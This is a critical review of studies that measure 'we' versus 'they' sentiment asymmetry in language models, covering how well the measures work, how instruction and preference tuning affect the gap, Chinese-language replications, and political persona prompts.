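LIWC finds just over half as many negative sentences as RoBERTa, but this wouldn't change the odds ratio much if it missed the same fraction after each stem. By RoBERTa's count, about 22% of "they" sentences and 12% of "we" sentences are negative, for an odds ratio of 2.07. If a tool caught only 56% of the negative sentences after each stem, the ratio would still be about 1.95. It would be a bigger problem if a tool missed polite criticism of "them" more often than gloom about "us", and we can't rule that out from the combined shares.

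Other researchers have found the gap with different measures. Prama and colleagues report it in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3.0 and two other models, by comparing word frequencies and embeddings, among other methods. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, the same team gave each of four models 75 matched pairs of prompts and scored the 30-token continuations with LabMT, a list of 10,219 English words rated for happiness from 1 to 9. The "we" continuations scored higher in all four models, by 0.108 in Llama-2 7B and just under 0.06 in each of the other three.

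Another result in the same paper seems to go the other way. Before generating the longer texts, the researchers scored the models' next-word predictions by subtracting the probability of unhappy words from that of happy ones. The average was 0.277 for ingroup prompts and 0.293 for outgroup prompts in GPT-2 Small, and 0.175 and 0.246 in Llama-2 7B. The outgroup figure is also higher in the other two models. The paper defines a higher score as more positive, so at face value the next word is happier after "they". The researchers nevertheless describe the longer continuations as showing that the next-word difference persists. Until someone explains the discrepancy, only the 30-token result of these two supports the usual asymmetry.

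### Do other opening words give the same result?

An effect that depended on the exact words "We are" and "They are" would be of little interest. Hu and colleagues report similar results with five other pairs: "We believe" and "They believe", "We often" and "They often", "We typically" and "They typically", "Our way is" and "Their way is", and "Ours is" and "Theirs is".

"They believe" is a particularly useful stem because "they" rarely refers to objects in it, and because it is an unlikely way to start a company profile. "Theirs is" is less useful, since it usually introduces a possession.

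However, the article describes these stems in its methods for a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. That training more than doubled the odds ratios. The agreement shows that the effect of the partisan training doesn't depend on "We are" and "They are", but it is weaker evidence about ordinary base models. Their asymmetry is much smaller, and a small gap is harder to detect with an imperfect stem.

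In the preprint, Hu and colleagues ran a different check, this time on ordinary base models. They put a conversation between a person and an AI assistant before the stem. A second person then joins in, explains that they are facing "a bit of a creative challenge", and asks for help completing a sentence that starts with "We are" or "They are". Every model tested this way showed significant outgroup hostility, which was clearly stronger than ingroup solidarity. Some models showed less solidarity than with the bare stem.

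The drop in solidarity fits the explanation that a bare "We are" prompts models to write company introductions, which would be out of place in a chat. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the conversations changed other things too. Hu and colleagues read some of the conversations, found negative attitudes towards outgroups, and suggest that these raised the hostility scores. They conclude that context influences the bias but that the bias is "more deeply entrenched than that". The gap did persist, which supports their conclusion, but its size and the balance between solidarity and hostility clearly depend on what comes before the stem.

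### Is a negative sentence about "them" hostile?

Someone can write a negative sentence about a group out of sympathy. A sentiment classifier would probably label the invented examples "They are starving" and "They are still in hospital after the crash" as negative, though neither expresses dislike. News reports contain many such sentences, more often about "them" than "us" because reporters seldom write about themselves. The outgroup hostility score counts these sentences the same way as the OPT-IML-30B sentence that calls "them" "dumb f**ks".

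Negative sentences about "us" can be equally harmless, like BLOOM-1.1B's apology to a customer. GPT-2 continued "We are" with "seeing many, many things go wrong on an economic level", which is gloomy but not insulting. Such sentences raise the share of negative "we" sentences and so *lower* the hostility ratio.

The comparison can also miscount real hostility. "We are sick of these people" attacks an outgroup, but because it starts with "We are", labeling it negative would reduce the measured hostility. "They are moving into our street" can be menacing without a negative word. The measure can therefore overstate or understate hostility, and it is hard to tell which error is more common without reading a sample of the sentences.

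Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They write that their method simplifies complex phenomena and is "not meant as a sentence-level classifier" of solidarity or hostility. This defence works for random errors, which tend to average out over 2,000 sentences, but not for systematic ones. If models write more sentences about victims after "They are" than after "We are", adding more sentences won't correct the error. A better test would have readers, or a second classifier, separate contempt and abuse from misfortune, and then compare how often each follows the two stems.

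### Is "they" worse than neutral?

Both scores compare "we" with "they", and neither compares them with a third stem. This makes it hard to separate favouring insiders from disliking outsiders, which are different things, as Brewer argued about people. *Us and Them*, the pronoun study by Perdue and colleagues, could begin to separate them because it also included a meaningless "xxx".

Suppose a model's "we" sentences are 50% positive and 10% negative, and its "they" sentences are 35% positive and 20% negative. The solidarity ratio is then 1.86 and the hostility ratio is 2.25, close to the pooled results in the main study. The table gives three results the researchers might have found if they had also tested a neutral stem. All the numbers in this example are invented.

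| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| "They are" | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Neutral stem, case A | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Neutral stem, case B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Neutral stem, case C | 25% | 45% | 30% |

In case A, completions for "they" are as positive as those for the neutral stem, and completions for "we" are more positive. In case B, completions for "we" match the neutral stem and those for "they" are less positive, which is what "outgroup hostility" suggests. In case C, both are more positive than the neutral stem, but "we" more so than "they". The published scores would be identical in all three cases.

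The two ratios are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If something makes a model's "we" sentences more positive overall, some neutral sentences become positive, which raises the solidarity ratio, and some negative ones become neutral, which raises the hostility ratio. Both ratios rise even though the "they" sentences haven't changed. A model can still show one effect without the other, as Gemma-7B-IT does, with high hostility and no significant solidarity. But finding both in a model doesn't mean that it is biased both for the ingroup and against the outgroup.

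The missing baseline is what a model writes when no group is involved, and the classifier's neutral label does not measure that. Gemma-7B has a hostility ratio of 8.42, yet according to the preprint's supplement it wrote 477 positive sentences and only 147 negative ones after "They are". That is good evidence that the model does not mostly abuse outsiders. But models may write mostly positive sentences after almost any opening, in which case 477 to 147 could still be less positive than usual.

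A neutral stem is hard to choose. "It is" usually refers to things, "You are" addresses the reader, and "People are" may invite generalizations about human nature, often unflattering ones. It is probably best to use several neutral stems and see whether "they" falls below all of them. This would require no new theory and little extra computing, and it would show whether "outgroup hostility" is the right name for the second score.

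### Does the model have a group to belong to?

According to social identity theory, people favour their own groups in order to think well of themselves. The sentence-completion test doesn't assign the model to a group, and "we" has no fixed meaning in it. "We" refers to "a group of talented young people" in one GPT-2 sentence and to an apologetic business in the BLOOM sentence. In a sentence that Hu and colleagues quote from davinci, the original GPT-3, "we" seems to mean everyone alive, at a time when the whole of society is rethinking its relationships. These sentences share no single ingroup for the model to favour.

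In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary in the same journal as the main study, Savcisens (2025) writes that many models mirror the "us versus them" thinking seen in people. He explains that they have probably absorbed the prejudices in their training text. This explanation fits the "as if" in his title, because a model can reproduce the way members of a group write without being a member itself.

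*Localized, unstable, and entangled* defines the bias more explicitly, as a measurable difference in what models write under "we" and "they" prompts, without claiming that the models have social identities or conscious loyalties. Savcisens could accept this definition, since his explanation doesn't require a model to belong to a group either. The definition also fits the practical concern that one-sided text may influence readers, regardless of what produced it.

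But if "bias" means only a difference in output, then company introductions and sympathetic news reports count as bias whenever they produce that difference. Readers could then infer nothing about prejudice from the word. To use "bias" in the stronger sense of prejudice, researchers would need to show that the difference remains when both stems clearly refer to comparable groups of people, or that models with a larger difference also treat outsiders worse in other tasks.

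Assigning the model a group can still leave it unclear who "they" are. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* uses prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and changes only the pronoun for the outgroup version, giving "Consider yourself liberals. They are so". Because liberals are the only group mentioned, the natural reading is that "they" are liberals too. On that reading, the outgroup prompt tests a change of viewpoint on the same group rather than an attitude towards a rival. Naming both groups in the prompt would avoid the ambiguity.

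## Do instruction tuning and preference tuning reduce the asymmetry?

Tuned models generally show a smaller gap between "we" and "they" sentences than base models do, and outgroup hostility often disappears. But Hu and colleagues gave most of the tuned models a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. In models that could take both prompts, switching between them sometimes changed the result more than tuning did.

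### The tuned models as a group

The supplement to the preprint by Hu and colleagues lists 28 tuned models that got the instruction prompt, which puts a random web sentence before the request. All 28 have hostility ratios below 2, and only Google's Flan-UL2-20B has a solidarity ratio above 2 (2.23). The contrast with base models on solidarity is weak, because about half of them are also below 2. The medians, calculated here from the individual ratios, are more informative.

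| Group | Prompt | Median solidarity ratio | Median hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 base models | Default | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 28 tuned models | Instruction | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A typical tuned model therefore has no hostility gap under this prompt. GPT-4's ratio is 1.00, although its 95% confidence interval (0.71 to 1.42) is also consistent with a modest gap in either direction. Llama 2-70B-chat and three other models have ratios of about 0.7, so their "we" sentences were negative somewhat more often than their "they" sentences.

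Solidarity is more persistent than hostility: at the study's strict threshold, nine of the 28 models show solidarity, while only two, Dolly2.0-3B and Dolly2.0-12B, show hostility. Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining ingroup bias may be linked to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear. They don't test this, and a chatbot that has learned to sound like a friendly company would produce much the same result.

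### Instruction tuning lowered hostility, mostly in one family

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, Hu and colleagues compared tuned models with base models of the same family and size (OPT-IML with OPT, BLOOMZ with BLOOM, and Dolly 2.0 with Pythia). In the pooled regression, instruction tuning multiplied the hostility ratio by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.85), which would reduce a ratio of 2.15 to 1.63. The solidarity ratio did not change detectably (a factor of 1.02).

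BLOOMZ and OPT-IML received the same default prompt as their base models, so a change of prompt can't explain their results. The table gives the default-prompt ratios for all nine pairs.

| Base model → tuned model | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M → BLOOMZ-560M | 1.60 → 1.02 | 1.58 → 1.13 |
| BLOOM-1.1B → BLOOMZ-1.1B | 1.58 → 1.82 | 2.07 → 1.42 |
| BLOOM-1.7B → BLOOMZ-1.7B | 2.54 → 1.70 | 2.76 → 1.13 |
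| BLOOM-3B → BLOOMZ-3B | 1.82 → 1.73 | 2.08 → 1.15 |
| OPT-1.3B → OPT-IML-1.3B | 1.80 → 1.71 | 1.71 → 1.55 |
| OPT-30B → OPT-IML-30B | 1.93 → 2.52 | 1.87 → 2.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B → Dolly2.0-3B | 2.17 → 2.31 | 1.83 → 2.69 |
| Pythia-6.9B → Dolly2.0-7B | 1.96 → 1.80 | 2.10 → 1.70 |
| Pythia-12B → Dolly2.0-12B | 1.97 → 1.96 | 2.17 → 1.91 |

The drop in hostility comes almost entirely from BLOOMZ, whose average ratio is 1.21, compared with 2.12 for BLOOM. In the other five pairs, the average rises slightly, from 1.94 to 2.08, because OPT-IML-30B and Dolly2.0-3B are both more hostile than their base models. Something about how BLOOMZ's developers tuned it reduced outgroup hostility, but instruction tuning did not reliably do so in the other models.

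Across the four model sizes, 17% of BLOOM's "they" sentences were negative, compared with 12% of BLOOMZ's, while the share of negative "we" sentences rose slightly, from 9% to 10%. BLOOMZ also wrote fewer positive sentences after both stems. Its sentences are generally more neutral, which leaves less room for sentiment to differ between the two stems.

### Preference-tuned models had much lower ratios

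Hu and colleagues also report that preference-tuned models tended to show less solidarity and less hostility than base models. The individual ratios in the preprint's tables show the size of the differences. Tulu 2 DPO is a version of Llama 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Starling and OpenChat are open chat models.

| Base model (default prompt) → preference-tuned model (instruction prompt) | Solidarity | Hostility |
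|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B → Llama 2-7B-chat | 2.22 → 1.37 | 3.87 → 0.79 |
| Llama 2-13B → Llama 2-13B-chat | 1.69 → 1.39 | 5.65 → 0.94 |
| Llama 2-70B → Llama 2-70B-chat | 2.12 → 1.11 | 4.67 → 0.72 |
| Llama 2-7B → Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 2.22 → 1.39 | 3.87 → 1.53 |
| Llama 2-13B → Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 1.69 → 1.04 | 5.65 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2-70B → Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 2.12 → 0.92 | 4.67 → 0.79 |
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-7B-Instruct | 1.74 → 1.77 | 3.01 → 1.38 |
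| Mistral-7B → Starling-7B | 1.94 → 1.13 | 3.00 → 0.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B → OpenChat3.5-7B | 2.15 → 0.97 | 3.76 → 0.68 |

Hostility fell in all nine comparisons, typically to about a fifth of its starting value, and solidarity fell in eight. The last pair is poorly matched because Mixtral is much larger than OpenChat3.5-7B. But Mixtral's own tuned version, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, also has low ratios (1.14 and 0.99), so a better match would not have changed the conclusion.

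The chat models in these comparisons had instruction tuning before their preference tuning, so the difference includes the effects of both. They were also given a different prompt from the base models. The base models compared are mostly ones with unusually high, unstable hostility ratios, which exaggerates the apparent drop.

### How much of the drop comes from the prompt?

Hu and colleagues name six models that could respond to both prompts: the three sizes of Dolly 2.0, Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct, text-bison and Gemma-7B-IT. The preprint's tables include a seventh, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Each model is compared with itself, so any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt and the settings used with it.

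| Model | Solidarity, default → instruction prompt | Hostility, default → instruction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly2.0-3B | 2.31 → 1.19 | 2.69 → 1.89 |
| Dolly2.0-7B | 1.80 → 0.98 | 1.70 → 1.43 |
| Dolly2.0-12B | 1.96 → 0.99 | 1.91 → 1.96 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 2.01 → 1.45 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| text-bison | 0.96 → 1.54 | 1.03 → 1.03 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.94 → 1.32 | 8.66 → 1.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2.61 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 1.59 |

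Hu and colleagues reasonably call the outcome mixed. They also write that both of text-bison's scores increased under the instruction prompt, but its hostility ratio is unchanged in these tables.

At 12B, the base model Pythia has a solidarity ratio of 1.97. Dolly 2.0, which is tuned from Pythia, has a ratio of 1.96 with the same default prompt, so tuning barely changed the bias. Switching Dolly to the instruction prompt cut its ratio to 0.99. Comparing only Pythia under the default prompt with Dolly under the instruction prompt would make it look as if tuning alone had removed the bias.

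In Gemma, the prompt changed the hostility ratio far more than tuning did. With the default prompt, the ratio is 8.42 for the base model and 8.66 for the tuned model. With the instruction prompt, the tuned model's ratio falls to 1.27. Llama 2 also has an extreme ratio under the default prompt, but its chat versions were run only with the instruction prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in Llama 2's ratio to tuning, but the change of prompt alone produced a drop about as large in Gemma.

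A likely reason is that the random web sentence gives both stems similar topics. After a sentence about a bakery, "we" and "they" are both likely to be bakers or customers. With the bare stem, the model also generates the topic, and some of the hostility ratio comes from grimmer topics after "They are".

The conversation-style prompt didn't have this effect. Base models still showed hostility, and more of it than solidarity, after excerpts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. But this prompt isn't a substitute for the instruction prompt, because the conversations themselves contain negative attitudes towards outgroups.

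The study didn't test a base model with the same context as the tuned models. The base model wouldn't have to understand the request, because the researchers could put a random C4 sentence before "We are" or "They are" and let the model continue. If base Llama 2's hostility ratio fell from 4.67 to about 1, the prompt would explain the chat model's result. If the ratio stayed near 4.67, tuning would be the better explanation.

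Tulu 2 and OLMo are each available both with instruction tuning only and with DPO added. All of these models got the instruction prompt, so comparing the two versions of each is one way to examine preference tuning with the prompt held constant.

| Before → after preference tuning | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B → Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 1.27 → 1.39 | 0.99 → 1.53 |
| Tulu-2-13B → Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 1.63 → 1.04 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
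| Tulu-2-70B → Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1.39 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.79 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT → OLMo-7B-Instruct | 1.72 → 1.77 | 0.97 → 1.38 |

Preference tuning removed the solidarity gap in the two larger Tulu models, but not in the two 7B models. In the larger models, the confidence intervals before and after preference tuning don't overlap. The hostility ratios rose in some models and fell in others, with overlapping intervals, and all four were already close to 1 before preference tuning.

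So the evidence that tuning reduces these biases is much weaker than the overall comparison suggests. Instruction tuning reduced hostility in BLOOMZ but not consistently in other models, and it left solidarity roughly unchanged. Preference tuning can reduce solidarity in larger models. Hostility is much lower in chatbots than in base models, but the prompt may account for some or even most of that difference, and the published comparisons can't separate its effect from that of tuning. Hu and colleagues' statement that these techniques are "effective at reducing social identity bias" is too confident.

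### Newer chat models still show a gap, on a different measure

Prama and colleagues tested five newer models, listed in the table below, and also gave them political personas. They call these models "foundational" in their abstract, a word Hu and colleagues use in their preprint for base models, but GPT-4.1 and Grok are chat products with further training. Prama and colleagues describe giving the models a bare stem in the main text, but the prompts in their appendix are requests that include the advice "Try to be creative". Their results are therefore mainly evidence about tuned models rather than base models.

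The researchers generated 2,000 sentences per model and had GPT-4.1 score each one for us-versus-them bias, from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). On 500 sentences that people had also scored, GPT-4.1's scores differed from theirs by an average of 12.6 points, the smallest error of the five judges tried.

| Model, without a political persona | Average score for "We are" | Average score for "They are" |
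|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3.0 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2.0 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

These scores can't be compared with odds ratios, because an odds ratio compares the two stems and each of these scores is an average for one set of sentences. The paper concludes that every model except DeepSeek shows outgroup hostility, but DeepSeek's "they" score is higher than GPT-4.1's and nearly the same as Grok's. The paper gives no cutoff that would explain the exception.

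An average score of 45, let alone 60, looks too high for the sentences in the paper. On its illustrative scale, "They are often misguided but mean no harm" gets 25. The sample completions from GPT-4o include "They are growing tomatoes in their backyard" and "They are learning how to play the piano". In the setting without a political persona, the words most closely associated with "they" are "lovely", "gorgeous" and "beautiful".

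Prama and colleagues also scored the sentences with the LabMT word list, which doesn't depend on GPT-4.1. On its 1-to-9 happiness scale, "they" sentences scored 0.47 points lower than "we" sentences. The "they" sentences contained more words like "fear", "crime" and "blame", and fewer like "proud" and "freedom". However, part of the gap comes from the stem the researchers supplied, because "we" itself counts as a happy word and appears less often in the "they" sentences. They could have avoided this by dropping the first two words of each sentence before scoring it.

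The same researchers tested OLMoE, a fully open model, with the same prompts. It averaged only 20.0 for "we" and 12.7 for "they". The researchers attribute this to its training text, which included no social media, but OLMoE also differs from the other five models in size, design and tuning, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

### Training a model to write neutral sentences

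General-purpose tuning doesn't target this asymmetry, so any reduction is a side effect. Prama and colleagues propose a method that does target it, called ION, for Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization. They build the training data as follows:

1. A model writes "We are" and "They are" sentences as itself, as a conservative and as a liberal.
2. GPT-4.1 scores the sentences for bias, and the researchers keep those above a threshold.
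3. GPT-4.1 labels each remaining sentence as ingroup or outgroup bias and explains why.
4. GPT-4.1 then produces a neutral version.

One of the sentences, which scored 75, is "They are so naive about the dangers of socialism, it's almost cute". Its neutral version, "They have an optimistic view of socialism, without focusing much on its potential risks", keeps the criticism but removes the sneer.

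The final set has 3,000 sentences, half for each stem. ION first fine-tunes a model to produce the neutral text when given the original sentence, then applies DPO with the neutral text as the preferred answer and the biased judgment from step 3 as the rejected one.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate program to reward good answers, unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works directly on the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Before training starts, the developers save a frozen copy of the model. For each pair of answers they then compute this penalty:

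penalty = −log σ( β · [ log(*p*₊ / *q*₊) − log(*p*₋ / *q*₋) ] )

- *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer.
- *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities that the frozen copy gives to the same answers.
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the penalty responds to the difference.
- σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

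At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the neutral answer and halves that of the biased one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ(0.139) is 0.535 and the penalty falls to 0.63. Training continues to adjust the model to lower the penalty across all the pairs. Because the formula measures change from the frozen copy, a preference for the neutral answer that the model already had does not lower the penalty.

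Prama and colleagues applied ION to three models and scored the results with GPT-4.1 again. Showing the models one to three examples in the prompt, without any training, lowered the scores much less. These are the scores without a political persona:

| Model | Stem | Before | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | ION (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | "We are" | 64.1 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | "They are" | 75.4 | 28.5 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
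| GPT-2 | "We are" | 68.7 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | "They are" | 65.7 | 33.5 | 28.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-2 | "We are" | 64.5 | 27.8 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2 | "They are" | 56.7 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

According to the abstract, ION reduced "sentiment divergence by up to 69%", but the paper doesn't specify which result this refers to. The closest matches are the "we" scores of GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which both fell by 69%, but these are bias scores assigned by GPT-4.1, not differences in sentiment. The 69% reduction is also not the largest, since LLaMA-7B's "they" score fell by 76%. The gap in LabMT happiness is a difference in sentiment, and it fell by 89%, from 0.47 to 0.05. But 0.47 is also the figure for the original five models, most of which never went through ION, so the comparison may be between different models.

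The scoring is also partly circular, because GPT-4.1 chose the biased sentences, supplied the neutral versions and graded the trained models. A model could do well by learning to write what GPT-4.1 labels neutral. After ION, "excited", "pleased" and "proud" were still more common in "we" sentences, alongside "family-owned", "services" and "announce". This reads like company publicity, which GPT-4.1 may rate as unbiased even though it is just as cheerful as before. Human readers who did not know which sentences came from the trained models would be a better check.

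Prama and colleagues didn't test whether the models kept their general abilities after ION. They checked only the vocabulary, where the type-to-token ratio barely changed (0.97 before, 0.96 after) and the share of content words fell from 0.52 to 0.45. These measures don't show whether a model has become worse at answering questions or following an argument.

### No results for models from 2026

There appear to be no published results of this test for models released in 2026. The most recent paper, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, covers no model newer than Llama 3 and mainly examines the models' internal workings, finding that fine-tuning reorganizes them. The comparisons above are also all in English, though *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers ten Chinese models. Developers have changed their tuning methods considerably since GPT-4 and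 Llama 2, so current models may not share the low hostility ratios of those chatbots or the high scores of GPT-4.1.

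## Does the asymmetry hold in Chinese, for named groups and for assigned personas?

Chinese models also tend to write more positively after "we" than after "they", though in many of them the gap is small. The gap persists for most kinds of groups named in the stem. Telling a chat model to speak as an American conservative or liberal makes its sentences much more partisan, but this may have more to do with how the model imitates partisans than with any leaning of its own.

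### The test in Chinese

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the English test to Mandarin and ran it on ten Chinese models. Five are base models: Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen-7B, Baichuan2-7B-Base, GLM-4-9B-HF and Yi-1.5-6B. The other five are instruction-tuned: Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-Turbo and Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard.

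The researchers used eight stems, each with a matching "they" version: "We are", "Ours is", "We usually", "Our way is", "We often", "We believe", "We think" and "We feel". These stems, together with others that name a group, produced 297,600 responses.

In the English test, "they" may refer to objects. Written Chinese avoids this weakness because writers normally use 他们 for people and 它们 for things and animals. Sentences about objects are therefore unlikely to explain a gap between "we" and 他们, but company introductions still could.

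Three classifiers labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative: commercial tools from Alibaba and Baidu, and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers used the majority label, or DeepSeek's if all three disagreed. Three of the researchers, all native speakers, also agreed on labels for 200 random sentences, and the automatic labels matched 83.5% of theirs.

However, the examples in DeepSeek's instructions may have biased its labels. The positive example is "We are the best mentors in your life", and the negative one is "They are hesitant and lost". The neutral example also starts with "we", so the instructions included no positive or neutral example about "them" and no negative one about "us". The other two classifiers limit the effect of any bias, but the 83.5% figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour "we". Even a slight bias could matter, because many of the measured gaps are small.

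### Small gaps in sentiment

The odds ratios for both solidarity and hostility were above 1 in every model except Qwen3-8B-Base, which showed no ingroup solidarity. Many of the ratios were only 1.0 to 1.2, compared with about 2 for a typical English base model. If 30% of a model's "they" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.2 means that about 34% of its "we" sentences are.

The base models showed substantially more hostility than solidarity, though without a neutral stem this again can't separate disliking outsiders from favouring insiders.

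The Chinese results are weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning often narrows the sentiment gap, but, like Hu and colleagues, they gave tuned models a different prompt from base models, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-8B is the only tuned model in the study with a base version of the same size, and the researchers describe it as an exception to the balanced pattern in the other tuned models. It also repeated itself so much that the filter for short and repetitive sentences kept only 15% of its "we" sentences and 23% of its 他们 sentences.

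### Toxicity as a second measure

Negative sentences aren't always hostile, and positive ones can be patronizing, so Liu and colleagues also scored the sentences with Perspective API. This Google tool estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion by being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A sympathetic sentence about someone's misfortune should in principle score low.

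The researchers used a linear regression to estimate the average difference in toxicity between "they" and "we" sentences, controlling for length and lexical diversity as in the sentiment test. In nearly all the models, "they" sentences scored higher, typically by 0.01 to 0.04, and this gap often persisted in tuned models whose sentiment was fairly balanced.

A gap of 0.04 is small on a scale from 0 to 1. It could come from slightly ruder wording in many sentences or from a few very abusive ones, and these have different consequences for users. The share of sentences above a high toxicity score would help distinguish the two.

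Perspective may also fail to distinguish describing an insult from making one. One of the study's sample sentences, from Qwen3-8B-Base, says that "they" are often seen as "thieves" or "swindlers". Another, from Yi-1.5-6B, says that women are often labeled "bad women". Either sentence could be the start of a complaint about prejudice. Toxicity is a closer measure of hostility than negative sentiment is, but someone still has to read the sentences to judge whether they are hostile.

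### Two written forms of "they"

Mandarin speakers pronounce both 他们 and 她们 as *tāmen*. In writing, 他们 is the default for men, mixed groups and people of unspecified gender, while 她们 refers only to women. The researchers could therefore make the outgroup female by changing one character.

The default form gave much the same hostility as the overall results. The feminine form gave more varied ones:

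- Several base models were more hostile after 她们 than after 他们.
- In tuned models, negative sentences were about equally likely after either form.
- Toxicity was higher after 她们 in several models, especially base models. In tuned models the difference was smaller.

These results suggest that some models write more offensively about women than about people in general. But 她们 also makes gender a likely topic, and a model that writes about sexism may use offensive words to describe what women face. Chinese has no equally common plural pronoun for men only, so the pronouns alone can't show whether referring to men would have the same effect. Stems that name men and women allow a more direct comparison.

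### Named groups in Chinese and English

Liu, Bono and Pierri (2025) compiled a list of 240 groups in 13 categories for *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*. They merged two earlier collections, one of which drew on China's Employment Promotion Law, social media and academic literature. One of the three researchers, a native speaker, then removed dated groups such as "COVID-19 patients", merged similar ones and split others. The categories are uneven, with 47 groups under gender and 45 under nationality, but only seven under religion and six under disease.

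The 2026 study put these groups into stems such as "As Shanghainese, we are" and "As Shanghainese, they are". It used four "we" stems and eight "they" stems for each group, with 50 continuations of each stem, for a total of 144,000.

As in the "Consider yourself liberals" prompts, "they" naturally refers to the named group, so the test doesn't measure attitudes towards a rival. But this also means a gap can't come simply from "we" and "they" referring to different kinds of people. The design pairs every group with both forms of "they", which produces contradictory stems such as "As males, 她们 are", where 她们 is the feminine form.

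Liu and colleagues report sentiment by category for only one model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They call it representative, although it was the one model without ingroup solidarity on the general stems. Both of its ratios were typically above 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, but they were near or below 1 for ethnicity and level of education.

In their discussion, the researchers instead list education among the categories with the strongest bias, alongside gender and nationality. This is probably a mistake. The results section is more reliable because it describes the plotted ratios directly, and the toxicity results don't support the claim about education either. There, the researchers name nationality, region and gender as the categories with the largest gaps.

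The researchers suggest that safety training may have suppressed negative sentences about some sensitive categories more than others. This probably doesn't explain Qwen3-8B-Base's results, because a base model hasn't had the later training that usually teaches a model to avoid such sentences. Differences in the training text are a simpler explanation, though the researchers didn't test it.

For sexual orientation, the toxicity gap was reversed, with "we" sentences scoring higher than "they" sentences. The researchers again suggest that tighter limits on sensitive topics may explain the result. Such limits could shrink the gap to zero, but they wouldn't by themselves reverse it.

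There is less evidence for named groups in English. In the supplement to their preprint, Hu and colleagues prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with stems such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and with equivalent stems for men, US Republicans, US Democrats and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those for stems that named no group. Naming the group therefore didn't remove the asymmetry, but the test covered only five groups and one small model from 2019.

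### Conservative and liberal personas

A persona prompt goes further than naming a group by telling the model who to be. Prama and colleagues told five chat models to consider themselves a conservative or a liberal in US politics and to write sentences starting with "We are" or "They are". GPT-4.1 again scored the sentences for us-versus-them bias from 0 to 100.

Both personas raised the scores for "they" sentences, and the conservative persona raised them more. These are the average scores for four of the models:

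| Model | No persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

For "we" sentences, the liberal persona scored higher than the conservative persona in LLaMA-3.1 (92.2 against 76.3) and Gemma-2.0 (85.5 against 81.4), while the two scored about the same in DeepSeek and Grok. Prama and colleagues conclude that conservative personas show more outgroup hostility and liberal personas more ingroup solidarity.

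Other results in the same paper support this less well. The researchers scored three models before training them to write neutrally, and ran the persona prompts on OLMoE, the open model which had scored low in their earlier test.

| Model | "We", liberal | "We", conservative | "They", liberal | "They", conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 79.1 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-2 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
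| Gemma-2 | 88.3 | 92.7 | 67.5 | 85.7 |
| OLMoE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

The conservative persona has the higher "we" score in three of the four models, including Gemma-2, which showed the opposite order earlier. The liberal persona leads by less than a point in GPT-2. The conservative persona is clearly more hostile only in Gemma-2. GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, so its persona scores mean little, but the other models' scores are enough to make the claim about liberal solidarity doubtful. The claim about conservative hostility is stronger, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the model.

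The prompt also didn't specify who "they" were. Several of the liberal persona's most typical "they" sentences praise "advocates for social justice", who sound like fellow liberals. The conservative persona's typical sentences accuse "them" of promoting socialism. This difference alone could make the conservative persona look more hostile.

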